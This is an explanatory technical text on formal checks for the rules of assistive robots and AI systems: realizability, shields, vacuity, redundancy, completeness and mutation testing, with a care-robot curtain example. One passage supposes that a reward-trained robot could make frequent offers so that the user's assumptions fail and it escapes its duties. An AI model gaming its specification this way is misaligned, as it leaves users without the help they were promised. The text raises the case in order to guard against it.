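According to *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (2025), this takes only a quadratic number of Pre computations. For full LTL, Pnueli and Rosner showed in 1989 that deciding realizability takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, which is much harder than deciding whether an LTL formula is satisfiable. *Fully Generalized Reactivity(1) Synthesis* (2024) gives the complexity of GR(1) as singly exponential in the number of propositions (yes-or-no variables), or polynomial if that number is fixed. With 10 propositions, singly exponential growth gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024, while doubly exponential growth gives 2 to the power of 1,024, which has 309 digits.

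A GR(1) specification can express deadlines with counters, but each counter multiplies the number of states, and a faster clock makes that multiple larger.

### Playing against the counter-strategy

When the system has no strategy that guarantees it obeys the rules, GR(1) tools can compute a counter-strategy, which is a strategy for the environment that forces every system to break a rule. For the shirt rule, the counter-strategy is to ask for whichever shirt the robot did not lay out. No fixed list of requests could force every robot to break the rule, because the request has to depend on the robot's choice.

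*Spectra* (2019) describes a specification language and a set of tools that let an engineer step through a counter-strategy. The engineer plays the system and tries to avoid breaking a rule, while the program plays the environment. For the curtain, the program would begin with a support call and a request at minute 0, then make another request at minute 10 if the engineer waited. A nurse who helped write the rules could play, lose a few times, and see what is wrong without reading any formulas. Full counter-strategies can be large, so Spectra also offers a much smaller and simpler summary.

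The tools also report an unrealizable core, a small subset of the rules that no system can guarantee together. If the signal rule is added to the support and delay rules, the core still contains only those two. Looking for an unsatisfiable core would miss this fault, because the three rules are consistent and so have no such core.

A tool can shrink an unrealizable core by deleting rules, as with an unsatisfiable one, because removing a rule never makes the system's task harder. The assumptions must stay fixed, since removing one gives the environment more freedom. Each test now requires solving a game, so the search is slow. *Unrealizable Cores for Reactive Systems Specifications* (Maoz and Shalom, 2021) introduces two algorithms: QuickCore, which speeds up the search, and Punch, which finds all the cores. Most of the specifications examined in the paper had more than one core, so if an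 engineer repairs only the one a tool reports, the next check will probably fail too.

### What NASA's FRET found

FRET, the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, is a free program from NASA that lets engineers write rules in structured English and check whether they are realizable. Each rule has up to six fields: a scope, a condition, the component that must act, the word "shall", a timing and a response. The support rule could read "Upon support_call Robot shall within 40 minutes satisfy curtain_opened". With *c* for the call and *o* for the opening, FRET's pattern for such rules gives this formula, if each step lasts one minute:

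G( (¬*c* ∧ X *c*) → X F[0,40] *o* ) ∧ ( *c* → F[0,40] *o* )

G means "always", X means "at the next step" and F[0,40] means "at some step from now to 40 steps from now". The first half of the formula covers a call that begins during the trace, and the second covers a call already present at the start. The duty arises only when *c* changes from false to true, so pressing the call button again while the signal is still on creates no new duty.

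That detail misled experts too. In *The Ten Lockheed Martin Cyber-Physical Challenges* (2020), Mavridou, Bourbouh and colleagues used FRET on a public set of flight-control problems. Their first version of one autopilot rule required the response only when the condition became true, although they wanted it whenever the condition held. They noticed the mistake by trying out values in FRET's simulator.

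The ten problems contain 74 requirements in English, and the team formalised 69. Of the other five, one needed a condition that lasted 10 seconds, which FRET could not yet express, one was outside the scope of the supplied model, and one was trivial. The team couldn't work out what the last two meant, even with a control engineer's help. The team then used the model checker Kind 2 to test 64 requirements against Lockheed Martin's models of the systems. It found that 23 held and 23 did not, and left 18 undecided.

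One failure turned out to be a fault in the requirements. When an autopilot is in its "transition" state, one rule requires it to switch to "standby" if the pilot is in control. Another requires it to switch to "nominal" if the system is supported and the sensor data is good. All three conditions can be true at once, but the autopilot can't enter both states. The team fixed this by adding "and the pilot is not in control" to the rule about the nominal state.

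Mavridou, Katis and colleagues then added a way to check realizability piece by piece. FRET links any two rules that mention the same output, then splits the rules into groups with no links between them. Rules in different groups may share inputs, because the system doesn't choose those. If a strategy exists for each group, the system can run all the strategies together, since no two of them set the same output. If any group has no strategy, the full set of rules has none either, as long as every group uses all the assumptions and those assumptions concern only inputs.

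For a controller that mixes liquids, this method divided 12 rules into six groups and found a fault in one of them. One rule opens a valve when somebody presses the start button while the tank is low, and another closes it when somebody presses the emergency button. Neither rule covers what happens when somebody presses both buttons together.

The table gives their results for six of the Lockheed Martin problems. The times are for the slower of the two algorithms they used. The faster one can wrongly report that a specification is unrealizable, and did so for the signal monitor.

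| Problem | Rules | Groups | Result | Time for all rules together | Time group by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot state machine | 13 | 3 | Unrealizable (two groups) | 1,525 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Control-loop regulators | 10 | 5 | Realizable | 100 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Triplex signal monitor | 6 | 1 | Realizable | 243 seconds | No split possible |
| Aeroplane with autopilot | 13 | 3 | Two groups realizable, one unknown | Over 12 hours | Over 12 hours |
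| Effector blender | 5 | 2 | Unknown | 1 second | 1 second |
| Neural network | 4 | 1 | Unknown | 270 seconds | No split possible |

Unlike GR(1) tools, these algorithms accept rules about unbounded numbers, for which no program can always decide realizability. They don't support goals without a deadline. The solver couldn't handle the non-linear arithmetic in the effector blender and one group of the aeroplane rules. Three of the six problems therefore ended without a full answer, which makes the method less dependable for systems with complicated physics.

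The same team found a simpler error in the requirements for a NASA flight control system. The requirements listed one rule as a duty of the system, but the rule mentioned only inputs. No system can guarantee such a rule, because it does not control its inputs. Listing "The user confirms every payment within five minutes" as a duty of an AI agent would be the same mistake.

Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) later tried FRET on a robot much like the one in the curtain example. In *Plenty to FRET About*, they turned 146 requirements from a hazard analysis of robot-assisted dressing into 117 distinct formal rules. One rule requires the robot to confirm a command immediately if it is ambiguous or risky. If the spoken command is incomplete or there is too much background noise, two other rules require the robot to use several channels, such as speech and gesture, before confirming. The robot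 therefore cannot obey all the rules when a command is both ambiguous and incomplete. The team proposed a new version of the confirmation rule but did not report whether it removed every conflict.

Many of the other failures occurred at the first moment of a trace, because nobody had specified the robot's starting state. The checker also timed out on several groups and crashed on one. Chakraborty and colleagues checked each of six categories of rules separately, so they could not have found a conflict between, for example, a safety rule and a communication rule.

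### What happens to a shield

A shield for rules with deadlines can be computed from the same set of viable states. It allows an action only if the next state is viable. In a viable state, at least one such action exists for every allowed input, so the shield always has an action to allow. If the specification is unrealizable, no starting state is viable and no shield can guarantee this. A tool that builds shields this way will then report failure instead of producing an unsafe shield.

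An engineer might respond by installing a simpler shield that blocks only actions that would immediately break a rule. With the support and delay rules, this shield appears to work for 40 minutes after the call. At minute 40, it has to block both opening the curtain, because of the delay rule, and leaving it shut, because of the support rule. The robot must do one or the other, so it will break a rule. Which one it breaks depends on the program's default, which the people who wrote the rules may never have considered. If the default is to do nothing, the person who called for help is left behind a closed curtain.

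Pranger and Könighofer's shields fall back on the least risky actions, so the robot can keep operating. However, the contradiction no longer causes an error message and appears only as a high computed risk in some states, which somebody has to look for.

Adding an assumption can hide the fault more thoroughly. If we assume that requests come at least 32 minutes apart, the support and delay rules are realizable and a shield exists. But under the definition that Mavridou, Katis and colleagues use, the rules no longer restrict the system once the environment breaks an assumption. A user who asks twice in ten minutes therefore releases the robot from every rule in the specification, including the support rule and any rule about privacy. An engineer can make the shield continue on a best-effort basis, but the proof does not cover what it does after that point.

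An extreme assumption such as "no user ever asks for the curtain" makes the two rules realizable but is false on most days. Some systems can also cause their own assumptions to fail. An assumption is safer when physics or another machine enforces it, as with a button that can't send two signals within a second. If an assumption depends only on users being patient, it is usually better to change the rules instead. Here, the delay rule could include the exception "unless a support call is waiting". New requests then couldn't extend the ban once support has been called, and any earlier ban would end in time for the robot to open the curtain before the deadline. This change makes the rules realizable without any assumption about how often people ask.

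### Is the environment really hostile?

Requiring a strategy that works against every environment can seem excessive. A specification might fail the test only because of a sequence of events that will never happen, such as users timing their requests so that a robot can't obey its rules.

This objection rests on a misunderstanding of what the game assumes. The "opponent" ensures that the check covers every allowed sequence, and many of the sequences it finds are ordinary. A frightened person might well call for support, ask for the curtain, and ask again ten minutes later. Somebody in a panic might press two buttons at once. The counter-strategy describes a specific scenario, and the people who wrote the specification can judge whether it is likely.

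Realizability is sometimes too strict a test. Suppose a robot must deliver an alert within a minute over a wireless network that can lose any message. This rule is unrealizable because the network might lose every message. But if each attempt has an independent 10 per cent chance of failing and the robot has time for ten attempts, the chance that all of them fail is one in ten billion, and few people would reject the rule over a risk that small.

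The alternative is to give the environment's moves probabilities and compute the highest probability with which any strategy obeys the rules. The authors then set a minimum, such as 99 per cent. For the curtain, suppose a dressed user calls for support and asks for the curtain at minute 0, then asks again in each later minute with probability *p*, independently of what happened before. The best strategy is to open the curtain in the first minute without a ban. It succeeds if some minute from 31 to 40 has no request in that minute or the 30 before it, which has probability:

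(1 − *p*)³¹ × (1 + 9*p*)

The robot succeeds about 98 per cent of the time if *p* is 0.1 per cent, but about 80 per cent of the time if *p* is 1 per cent. The answer therefore depends heavily on *p*, which the authors may have to guess. Treating the minutes as independent is also doubtful, because a user who has just called for help and been kept waiting is more likely than usual to ask again.

Realizability tools do not always accept rules that include a probability. Some of the dressing robot's requirements do, such as using several channels before confirming a command with a probability above 0.9. FRET removes the probability before it checks realizability and treats the response as compulsory every time. This makes the rule stricter, so a set of rules that fails the check might still be achievable at the required probabilities. Before changing the rules, a team that gets this result needs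 to examine the counterexample and may need a probabilistic model checker.

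## Vacuity: rules that are satisfied without constraining anything

A rule can pass the checks for consistency and realizability and still make no difference to what a system does. For example, a system that never receives a request obeys the rule "the system eventually answers every request" in every trace. A model checker therefore reports success, but this doesn't show whether the system would answer a request if it received one. A system that obeys a rule for a trivial reason like this satisfies it vacuously.

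The request rule for the curtain also holds vacuously if the sensor reports every user as under-dressed, as in the first section's example. The fault may lie in the real sensor or only in the model. For example, an engineer might set "under-dressed" to true as a placeholder in the model and forget to change it. A proof of the rule would then give no warning if the real robot ignored dressed users. When a rule holds, most model checkers return only that result (Ben-David and Kupferman, *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results*), so their output doesn't distinguish a vacuous pass from any other.

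### Replacing part of a rule and checking again

Engineers often guard against this by hand, writing a second formula for each rule to check that its trigger can occur. Beer, Ben-David, Eisner and Rodeh at IBM published the first general test in 1997. The test takes a rule that the model satisfies, replaces one part of it with the value that makes the rule hardest to satisfy, and runs the model checker again. If the model also satisfies the changed rule, the replaced part did not affect the first result.

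Which value is hardest depends on where the part stands. For a response it is "false", because the system can then never fulfil its duty. For a trigger it is "true", because the duty then arises at every moment. With *r* for a request, *d* for a sensor reading of "dressed", *o* for an opening of the curtain and one step per minute, the request rule is:

G( (*r* ∧ *d*) → F[0,30] *o* )

The table shows the three possible replacements in two models. In both, users sometimes ask the robot to open the curtain, and it does so only when the rule requires it. The sensor works in the first model and always reads "under-dressed" in the second.

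| Replacement | Resulting rule | Working sensor | Broken sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| *o* becomes false | No dressed user ever asks for an open curtain. | Fails | Holds |
| *r* becomes true | Whenever the user is dressed, the robot opens the curtain within 30 minutes. | Fails | Holds |
| *d* becomes true | The robot opens the curtain within 30 minutes of every request. | Fails | Fails |

If any row says "holds", the original pass is vacuous. The first row also shows why: the sensor never registers a dressed user asking.

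Larger parts of the formula, such as the whole response, don't need separate tests. Replacing a large part with its hardest value gives a rule at least as strong as replacing any piece inside it, so a model that passes the larger test also passes the smaller ones. The request rule therefore needs only three extra runs.

The IBM group left out some replacements that they expected to reveal nothing interesting. *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2003) uses a stricter definition that requires every part of the formula to affect the result.

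The IBM group reported that about 20 per cent of formulas typically passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, its specification or the model of its environment. The figure comes from the engineers' own experience with chips, so it is little evidence of how often rules for AI systems have the same fault. It does show that vacuous passes were a routine problem for experienced teams.

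### Witnesses: traces that show a rule at work

If the model fails the stronger rule produced by a replacement, the model checker returns a trace that breaks that rule. The trace still obeys the original rule, because every trace of the model does, so it shows a case in which the replaced part matters. Researchers call such a trace an interesting witness.

With the working sensor, the three failed replacements could give these witnesses:

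- A dressed user asks at minute 1, and the robot opens the curtain at minute 3.
- A dressed user sits by the window all morning without asking, and the curtain stays shut.
- An under-dressed user asks, and the robot leaves the curtain shut.

A nurse can read these witnesses and judge whether the robot is doing what the rule writers meant. Producing them takes no extra work because they come out of the vacuity test. Kupferman and Vardi studied the harder problem of finding single-trace witnesses for rules in branching temporal logic, which can describe several possible futures at once.

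But one witness is enough to pass the test. If the sensor reads "dressed" on just one morning a year, the model contains a trace in which a dressed user asks and the curtain opens, so the pass does not count as vacuous. The test therefore misses rules that almost never matter. Finding those requires counting how often each trigger occurs in realistic simulations or in the system's logs.

### When a vacuous pass is harmless

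Some vacuous passes don't point to a mistake. Ben-David and Kupferman discuss a rule that a traffic light must eventually turn green whenever a car approaches. Many lights turn green in rotation whether or not a car is waiting. Replacing "a car approaches" with "true" gives the rule "the light turns green again and again". These lights obey that rule too, so the test reports a vacuous pass. The original rule is still worth keeping if engineers apply the same rules to many kinds of traffic light.

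If too many reports are like this, engineers stop reading them. Some tools therefore report only certain kinds of vacuity, such as triggers that never occur. Ben-David and Kupferman propose ranking the reports instead. They imagine a random trace in which every yes-or-no signal is true with probability ½ at each step, and calculate the probability that the trace obeys the stronger rule. The lower this probability, the more suspicious it is that the model obeys that rule.

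For "whenever a request arrives, the system is eventually ready", the replacement "no request ever arrives" has probability (½)ⁿ over *n* steps. This falls towards 0 as *n* grows, so its report goes to the top of the list. The other replacement, "the system is ready again and again", has probability 1, so its report goes to the bottom.

This ranking is less reliable for rules with deadlines. Suppose a robot opens the curtain every 20 minutes, whether or not anyone asks. It obeys the stronger rule in the second row of the table, so it passes the request rule vacuously, as the traffic light did. But in a random trace, the chance that the user is dressed at a given step and no opening follows in the allowed 31 steps is (½)³², or about one in four billion. In an endless trace this is certain to happen eventually, so the stronger rule has probability 0 and the harmless vacuity report ranks as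 high as a report of a dead trigger. Ben-David and Kupferman suggest a refinement for formulas that begin with "always".

Some rules have triggers that should never occur. The rule that an assistive robot must call the emergency services within 300 seconds of a smoke alarm holds vacuously in a model of an ordinary week, in which no alarm sounds, but that is no reason to delete it. It is more useful to add a fire to the model and run the check again, which tests the rule and produces a witness in which the robot makes the call. If the system is supposed to prevent the trigger, as with a rule about what to do after dropping a patient's medicine, the engineer can force the failure in the model and see what the system does.

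### Checking the rules without a model

A team usually writes its rules before anyone has built a system or modelled one. Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues, in *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, adapt the test to this situation. They call a formula inherently vacuous if making some part of it as demanding as possible leaves its meaning unchanged. One of their examples is:

G( busy → F grant ) ∧ G( ¬busy → F grant )

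Here "busy" appears once as it is and once negated, so neither "true" nor "false" makes the formula hardest to satisfy in both places. The test instead replaces "busy" with a new variable *x* and requires the formula to hold however *x* changes over time. The resulting formula means "grants keep coming forever", and so does the original, because the system is always either busy or not. The condition about being busy therefore has no effect. The AWS policy has the same fault, since it allows a discount for orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100.

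A solver can run this test. The stronger formula always implies the original, so only the other direction needs checking. For a formula φ and a part ψ, the solver looks for a trace that satisfies:

φ ∧ ¬φ[ψ ← *x*]

The notation φ[ψ ← *x*] means φ with *x* in place of ψ. If no such trace exists, ψ has no effect. For LTL, checking this is no harder in theory than checking whether a formula is satisfiable.

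Fisman and colleagues prove that if a formula is vacuous in every system that obeys it, then some single part of the formula matters in none of those systems, so this test will not miss it. To see why, suppose each part matters in at least one system that obeys the formula. Take one such system for each part and combine them into a larger system that can start out as any of them. The combined system obeys the formula, and every part matters in it, so the formula is not vacuous there.

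The test is good at catching slips in logic. Suppose a beginner wants to write "once the error signal is on, it stays on forever" and produces:

G( error → (error U error) )

The expression "*p* U *q*" means that *q* is true now or at some later point, and *p* is true until then. If the error signal is on now, "error U error" is already true whatever happens next, even if the signal goes off a second later.

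Whether part of a formula has an effect can also depend on who controls the signals. Another of Fisman and colleagues' formulas holds if every busy signal is eventually followed by a grant while the system is not busy, or if grants keep coming forever. If "busy" is an input, no system can guarantee the first condition, because the environment can keep the signal on. Any system guaranteed to satisfy the formula must therefore satisfy the second condition, so the first has no effect. A plain satisfiability check does not detect this, and detecting it is as hard in the worst case as deciding realizability.

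In *Inherent Vacuity for GR(1) Specifications*, Maoz and Shalom (2020) developed such checks for the GR(1) fragment and found that vacuity was common in benchmark specifications from the literature. Their tool also finds a "vacuity core", which shows where the problem comes from. Removing the vacuous elements sometimes made computing a controller much faster. Vacuity was rarer in car projects at Bosch, where a check of more than 200 requirements from ten components found one case. Eight components had none, and one was too complex for the tool.

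### Redundant rules

A rule is redundant if the other rules imply it, so that removing it leaves *L*(*R*) unchanged. To test this, a solver searches for a trace that obeys all the other rules but breaks this one. If no such trace exists, the rule is redundant. Fisman and colleagues treat redundancy as a special case of inherent vacuity, in which a whole rule can be replaced with "true", which every trace satisfies, without changing the meaning of the set of rules.

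The small solver example in the first section was a redundancy check. It showed that the request rule is redundant alongside the signal and follow-through rules when the follow-through limit is 20 minutes, but not when it is 40. The request rule stays redundant up to a limit of 30 minutes. Above that, it forbids some traces that the other two rules allow.

Deleting a redundant rule leaves less text to review, which Feng and colleagues count as an advantage. But the request rule states what the user was promised, while the other two describe one way of keeping that promise. If someone deletes the request rule and later raises the follow-through limit to 40 minutes, no remaining rule limits the wait to 30. Rules also overlap because they come from different sources. Feng and colleagues mention a social norm of respecting a patient's privacy alongside a legal duty to protect data. Deleting the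 legal rule because the social one implies it would remove the record of a legal obligation.

In both cases it is safer to keep the rule and note which other rules imply it. The team can then repeat the check after every edit. If the rule is no longer redundant, somebody has weakened one of those rules, perhaps without realising it.

Whoever edits the specification has to remove redundant rules one at a time and run the solver again after each deletion. If two rules are exact copies, each is redundant, but deleting both loses the requirement. Fisman and colleagues cite an analysis of a real hardware block in which 9 of one set of 17 formulas were redundant, but the other 8 might not be enough on their own. An unrepaired vacuous conflict also distorts the redundancy check. While the request and waiting rules are both in the set, a solver will report any further rule about a dressed user's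 request as redundant.

### Making the environment break an assumption

Sometimes the system itself prevents a rule from applying. For example, the curtain robot also helps the user dress, and if it leaves the user half-dressed all day, it never has to open the curtain. The vacuity test gives the same result as with the broken sensor, so somebody has to look at the traces to see that the robot is the cause.

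A system can satisfy a whole specification vacuously in a similar way. The rules bind the system only while the assumptions hold, so the assumptions act as one large trigger. In *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, Maoz and Ringert (2016) call a specification non-well-separated if the system can satisfy it by preventing the environment from meeting the assumptions.

A user guide from Tel Aviv University for the Spectra tools gives the example of a robot that carries cargo between stations. The specification assumes that the robot will always eventually find a station again, and that while its motor is stopped it stays where it is, at a station or away from one. If the robot stops between two stations and never moves again, the first assumption is false and the specification no longer requires it to carry anything. The tools report these two assumptions as the core of the problem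 and leave out three others about the cargo sensor.

The assumption that requests from dressed users come at least 32 minutes apart, which made the support and delay rules realizable, can fail in the same way. Suppose the robot can offer to open the curtain, and the specification also includes the assumption that a dressed user always responds to an offer by asking for the curtain within a minute. If the user is dressed all day and the robot makes offers at minutes 0 and 10, either the user ignores an offer, which violates the new assumption, or the user makes two requests at most 11 minutes apart, which violates the 32-minute assumption. One assumption has failed by minute 11, so the robot can ignore a call for support at minute 12 and still satisfy its specification.

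A tool can look for this fault by solving another game, in which the system wins if it forces an assumption to fail. The specification is well-separated if the system has no winning strategy from any reachable state. Maoz and Ringert also compute strategies that show how the system could force an assumption to fail. They tested 79 specifications and found the problem was common.

A program that computes the controller can also rule out such behaviour. In *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*, Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert show how to compute controllers that never prevent an assumption from holding, even where they could. If the controller is a trained model instead, its developers need another safeguard, such as a rule that forbids the robot from offering within 32 minutes of an earlier offer or request.

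Such a rule is useful even for a specification that passes the check, because the check finds only failures that the system can force. Without the assumption that users respond to offers, for example, a user can stay silent and keep the requests 32 minutes apart, so repeated offers no longer force an assumption to fail. But most people would still answer, and a robot that learns from rewards might discover that frequent offers leave it with fewer duties.

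## Completeness: harms and cases that the rules leave open

The robot that makes too many offers breaks no rule, because nobody wrote a rule about offers. Most people would say that its rules are incomplete, but "complete" can mean at least three things:

- **Every case has a response.** The rules prescribe what the system should do for every combination of inputs.
- **The rules exclude every listed harm.** No trace in *L*(*R*) contains a harm that the authors have written down.
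- **The rules exclude every harm.** No trace in *L*(*R*) is harmful in any way, including ways that nobody has thought of.

A rule set can prescribe a response for every input and still fail to prevent some harms. The single rule "keep the curtain shut" covers every input and excludes every harm that an open curtain could cause, but it also keeps the curtain shut when a user behind it has called for help.

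A solver can check whether every case has a response and whether the rules exclude a particular listed harm, but not whether they exclude every harm. For that, the solver would need a formula that describes all harms, and nobody has one.

### Tables with a row for every case

Engineers often write requirements as tables, with one row for each case. In 1996, Heitmeyer, Jeffords and Labaw of the US Naval Research Laboratory described an automatic check for tables in a notation called Software Cost Reduction. Their method treats the system as an automaton that produces visible outputs when quantities in its environment change. It looks for missing cases, type errors, circular definitions and nondeterminism, where a table allows more than one result for the same input. They call this "consistency checking", although a missing case is a form of incompleteness.

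Suppose the authors of the curtain rules write this table for what the robot does when a user asks for an open curtain:

| Row | Condition | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user is dressed, it is daytime, and no support call is waiting. | Open the curtain within 30 minutes. |
| 2 | The user is under-dressed. | Keep the curtain shut. |
| 3 | A support call is waiting. | Open the curtain immediately. |

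Let *d* mean that the user is dressed, *n* that it is night and *s* that a support call is waiting. To check coverage, the solver looks for a case that fits no row:

¬[ (*d* ∧ ¬*n* ∧ ¬*s*) ∨ ¬*d* ∨ *s* ]

The solver finds one case that fits no row, in which a dressed user asks at night while no support call is waiting. To check that the rows are disjoint, the solver looks for a case that fits both rows in each pair. Row 1 can't overlap with either of the others. Rows 2 and 3 both apply when *d* is false and *s* is true, so they require the curtain both to stay shut and to open immediately for an under-dressed user who has called for support. Of the eight combinations of *d*, *n* and *s*, five fit exactly one row, one fits none, and two fit two rows.

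The check shows that the authors still have to make a decision, but not which decision is right. They could remove the overlap by limiting row 3 to dressed users, which protects the user's privacy, or by limiting row 2 to times when no support call is waiting, which brings help sooner.

The effect of a missing case depends on the kind of specification. A set of "when … then" rules allows the robot to do anything in a case that no rule mentions. If the specification is a table, the programmer who implements it has to make the robot do something, so the missing case gets whatever response the programmer chooses.

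A table covers every case exactly when its row conditions, joined by "or", form a tautology, a formula that is true for all values of its variables. *On the analysis needs when verifying state-based software requirements* describes a prototype tool that applies such tests to specifications with nested states, including one large specification from a real project. The paper's standard for completeness is stricter than the one used for the curtain table because it requires a response to every possible sequence of inputs as well as to each single input.

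The conditions in such specifications can be long. TCAS II, a system that warns pilots about nearby aircraft to prevent collisions, has to classify each aircraft it detects. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* gives the condition under which one model of TCAS II classifies an aircraft as "other traffic". It simplifies to:

*G* ∨ ( *L* ∧ ( ¬*B* ∨ ¬*R* ∨ ( ¬*P* ∧ ¬*T* ) ) )

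Here *G* means that the other aircraft is on the ground, *L* that the system has lost that aircraft's altitude reports, and *B* and *R* that the aircraft's bearing and range are valid. *P* and *T* mean that the aircraft meets the conditions for nearby traffic and for a potential threat. These six yes-or-no conditions have 64 combinations, and the formula is true for 45 of them. The conditions for all the other classes must therefore cover the remaining 19 combinations and none of the 45. Sixteen of the 19 concern an aircraft in the air that still reports its altitude. A reviewer could check 64 combinations by hand, but 20 conditions would have more than a million combinations.

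Some of those combinations may be impossible, which leads to false alarms. For example, the conditions *x* − *y* > 1200 and *x* ≤ *y* + 1200 can never both be true, but a tool that treats them as unrelated yes-or-no values may report a problem in the case where both hold. If most reports are false, engineers can easily miss the true ones. An SMT solver avoids these false alarms because it can reason about arithmetic.

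A table can also pass the coverage check only because it omits a possible input value. The curtain table allows only "dressed" and "under-dressed" for the user, but a real sensor sometimes gives no reading. The solver doesn't check those cases unless the value "unknown" is added to the table, and the coverage check then reports the ones that no rule covers.

### Checking the rules against a list

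To check for harms, the authors have to describe each one formally. Feng and colleagues use facts for this, the same kind of statement that their vacuous-conflict check uses to make a trigger occur. A fact can also describe what happens after the trigger, for example that an under-dressed user asks for an open curtain and the robot opens it within 30 minutes. Feng and colleagues then define two faults:

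- *R* is **insufficient** for preventing a harm *c* if *L*(*R*) ∩ *L*(*c*) ≠ ∅, which means that some trace obeys every rule and contains the harm.
- *R* is **over-restrictive** for a necessary behaviour *p* if *L*(*R*) ∩ *L*(*p*) = ∅, which means that no trace obeys every rule and contains the behaviour.

The request rule is not enough to prevent the harm just described. The solver might return a trace with a request at minute 1 and an opening at minute 3, because the rule's exception does not forbid the opening.

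One repair is to add a ban on opening the curtain, with its own time limit of 30 minutes. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* gives a similar curtain rule that ends with "in which case the robot does not open the curtains". In Feng and colleagues' rule language, a ban without a time limit covers only the moment of the trigger, so with that wording the robot could still open the curtain one minute after the request without breaking the rules.

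Even then, the curtain could open without any request. If the specification lists the harm more directly, as the curtain opening while the user is under-dressed, the solver finds a trace with a single event, in which the robot opens the curtain at minute 1 for an under-dressed user who never asked. Excluding this trace requires a rule that forbids opening the curtain whenever the user is under-dressed.

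The new ban can conflict with the request rule. Suppose a dressed user asks for the curtain to be opened at minute 1 and is under-dressed from minute 2 to minute 31. The robot can obey both rules only by opening the curtain in minute 1. Unless it always responds immediately, it risks reaching a point where it must break one of them. Specification writers therefore have to repeat the conflict and realizability checks after closing a gap.

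Feng and colleagues illustrate over-restrictiveness with a user who has fallen. One rule requires the robot to call for support within 10 minutes of the fall. Another requires it to leave the user within 15 minutes of that call. The authors also want the robot to be able to stay with the user for at least 30 minutes. If the fall happens at minute 0, the call comes at minute *c* and the robot leaves at minute *v*, the solver has to satisfy:

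0 ≤ *c* ≤ 10 and *c* ≤ *v* ≤ *c* + 15 and *v* > 30

The first two conditions imply *v* ≤ 25, so this is impossible. The two rules are consistent with each other, so no conflict check would flag them. The fault appears only because someone wrote down that the robot might need to stay.

Raising the 15-minute limit to 21 minutes makes the rules pass, but it is a poor repair. On a whole-minute clock, the only solution is for the robot to call at minute 10 and leave by minute 31. A robot that calls for support at minute 2 must still leave by minute 23, so the rules now let the robot stay long enough only if it delays the call as long as possible. The people writing the rules could detect this by describing the necessary behaviour more fully, with the robot calling within one minute and staying for 30.

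The over-restrictiveness check also shows only that the robot *can* stay. Under the revised rules, it could call for support and leave a minute later. If leaving early is harmful, the specification's writers have to add it to the list of harms and run the insufficiency check. A rule against leaving within 30 minutes of a fall would exclude the harm, but the rule about leaving after the call would then have to change too.

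The solver can also miss conflicts that depend on the meaning of the words in the facts and rules, because it treats each event as a separate symbol. *Normative Requirements Operationalization* gives an example with two rules for a low battery, one requiring the system to mute notifications and the other requiring it to send the user a warning. Muting notifications stops the warning from reaching the user, but the solver reports no conflict because it finds a trace that contains both events.

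Stating that two events cannot happen together, or that one always includes another, can only remove traces. Omitting such a relation can therefore make the insufficiency check raise a false alarm about a trace that could never happen. It can also make the over-restrictiveness check miss a real fault, because an impossible trace makes a necessary behaviour appear available. With the two battery rules, the solver would then wrongly report that the system can warn the user.

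### Changing the system to see whether a rule breaks

Authors can also look for gaps without a list of harms if they have a system, or a model of one, that already behaves well. They make a small change to it, called a mutation, and check the rules again. If the changed system still obeys every rule, no rule depends on the part that changed. This coverage test differs from the vacuity test in the previous section, which changes a rule instead of the system.

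Suppose the reference robot signals immediately when a dressed user asks, opens the curtain 15 minutes later, and otherwise leaves it alone. Its specification consists of the request, signal and follow-through rules. The table shows eight mutations:

| Change to the robot | Rule that it breaks |
|---|---|
| It never signals. | Signal |
| It signals two minutes late. | Signal |
| It never opens the curtain. | Request and follow-through |
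| It opens the curtain after 25 minutes. | Follow-through |
| It opens the curtain after 18 minutes. | None |
| It also opens the curtain for under-dressed users. | None |
| It sometimes opens the curtain for dressed users who haven't asked. | None |
| It closes the curtain one minute after opening it. | None |

The mutation score, the share of changes that break at least one rule, is 4 out of 8, or 50 per cent. The four changes that break no rule are more useful than the score. An 18-minute wait is harmless, so the rules don't need to exclude it. The other three suggest missing rules. A ban on opening while the user is under-dressed would catch one of these three and raise the score to 5 out of 8.

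The score is easy to inflate. Adding ten more robots that open the curtain after 26, 27 and so on up to 35 minutes would raise it from 50 to 78 per cent without improving the rules. Comparing two specifications is meaningful only if the same mutations are used for both.

### IronSpec: changing the specification

*IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024) starts with a program that has already been proved to meet its specification in Dafny, the language with a built-in verifier from the first section. It leaves the program unchanged, makes one small change to the specification, such as replacing "at most" with "less than", and runs the proof again. If the program also meets a stricter specification, the original allowed behaviour that the program never shows. A developer then has to judge whether the specification should allow it.

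For example, once somebody has asked, the request rule requires that "if the user is dressed, then the curtain opens within 30 minutes". A mutation could replace "if … then" with "if and only if". The reference robot also obeys this stricter rule if users ask only once a day. The two versions differ only in traces where an under-dressed user asks and the curtain opens within 30 minutes, so the mutation reveals that a ban on this is missing, even if nobody has listed the harm.

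Most mutations reveal nothing, so IronSpec discards them in stages. It drops mutated specifications that are weaker than or equivalent to the original, because any program that meets the original also meets them. It also drops mutations that make the specification vacuous. It then runs the full proof with each remaining mutation and keeps those for which the proof succeeds. It groups these by strength and shows the developer only the strongest ones.

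The framework's two other parts don't need a finished program. A sanity checker reads the specification without running a verifier and raises a serious warning if the conditions on a program's output don't refer to its input. This catches a specification for a sorting program that requires only that the output be in order, which a program could satisfy by always returning an empty list.

The other part is a method for writing small proofs about particular values. A developer might state that the sorting specification rejects the output 42, 500 for the input 42, 1, 500. If the verifier can't prove this, the developer asks it to prove that the specification accepts that output. If it succeeds, the developer has a counterexample to the specification.

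Goldweber and colleagues tried IronSpec on 14 specifications. Eight were small examples with planted errors. The other six came from real verified systems, and the team found ten errors in them, at least one in each. The developers confirmed all ten, although the file server's developers already knew about theirs.

| System | Errors | What was wrong | Source of the first hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS encryption library | 2 | Encryption and decryption could return a single zero byte for any input. | Sanity checker |
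| TrueSat, a logic solver | 2 | One method could ignore its input, and another left part of its output open. | Sanity checker |
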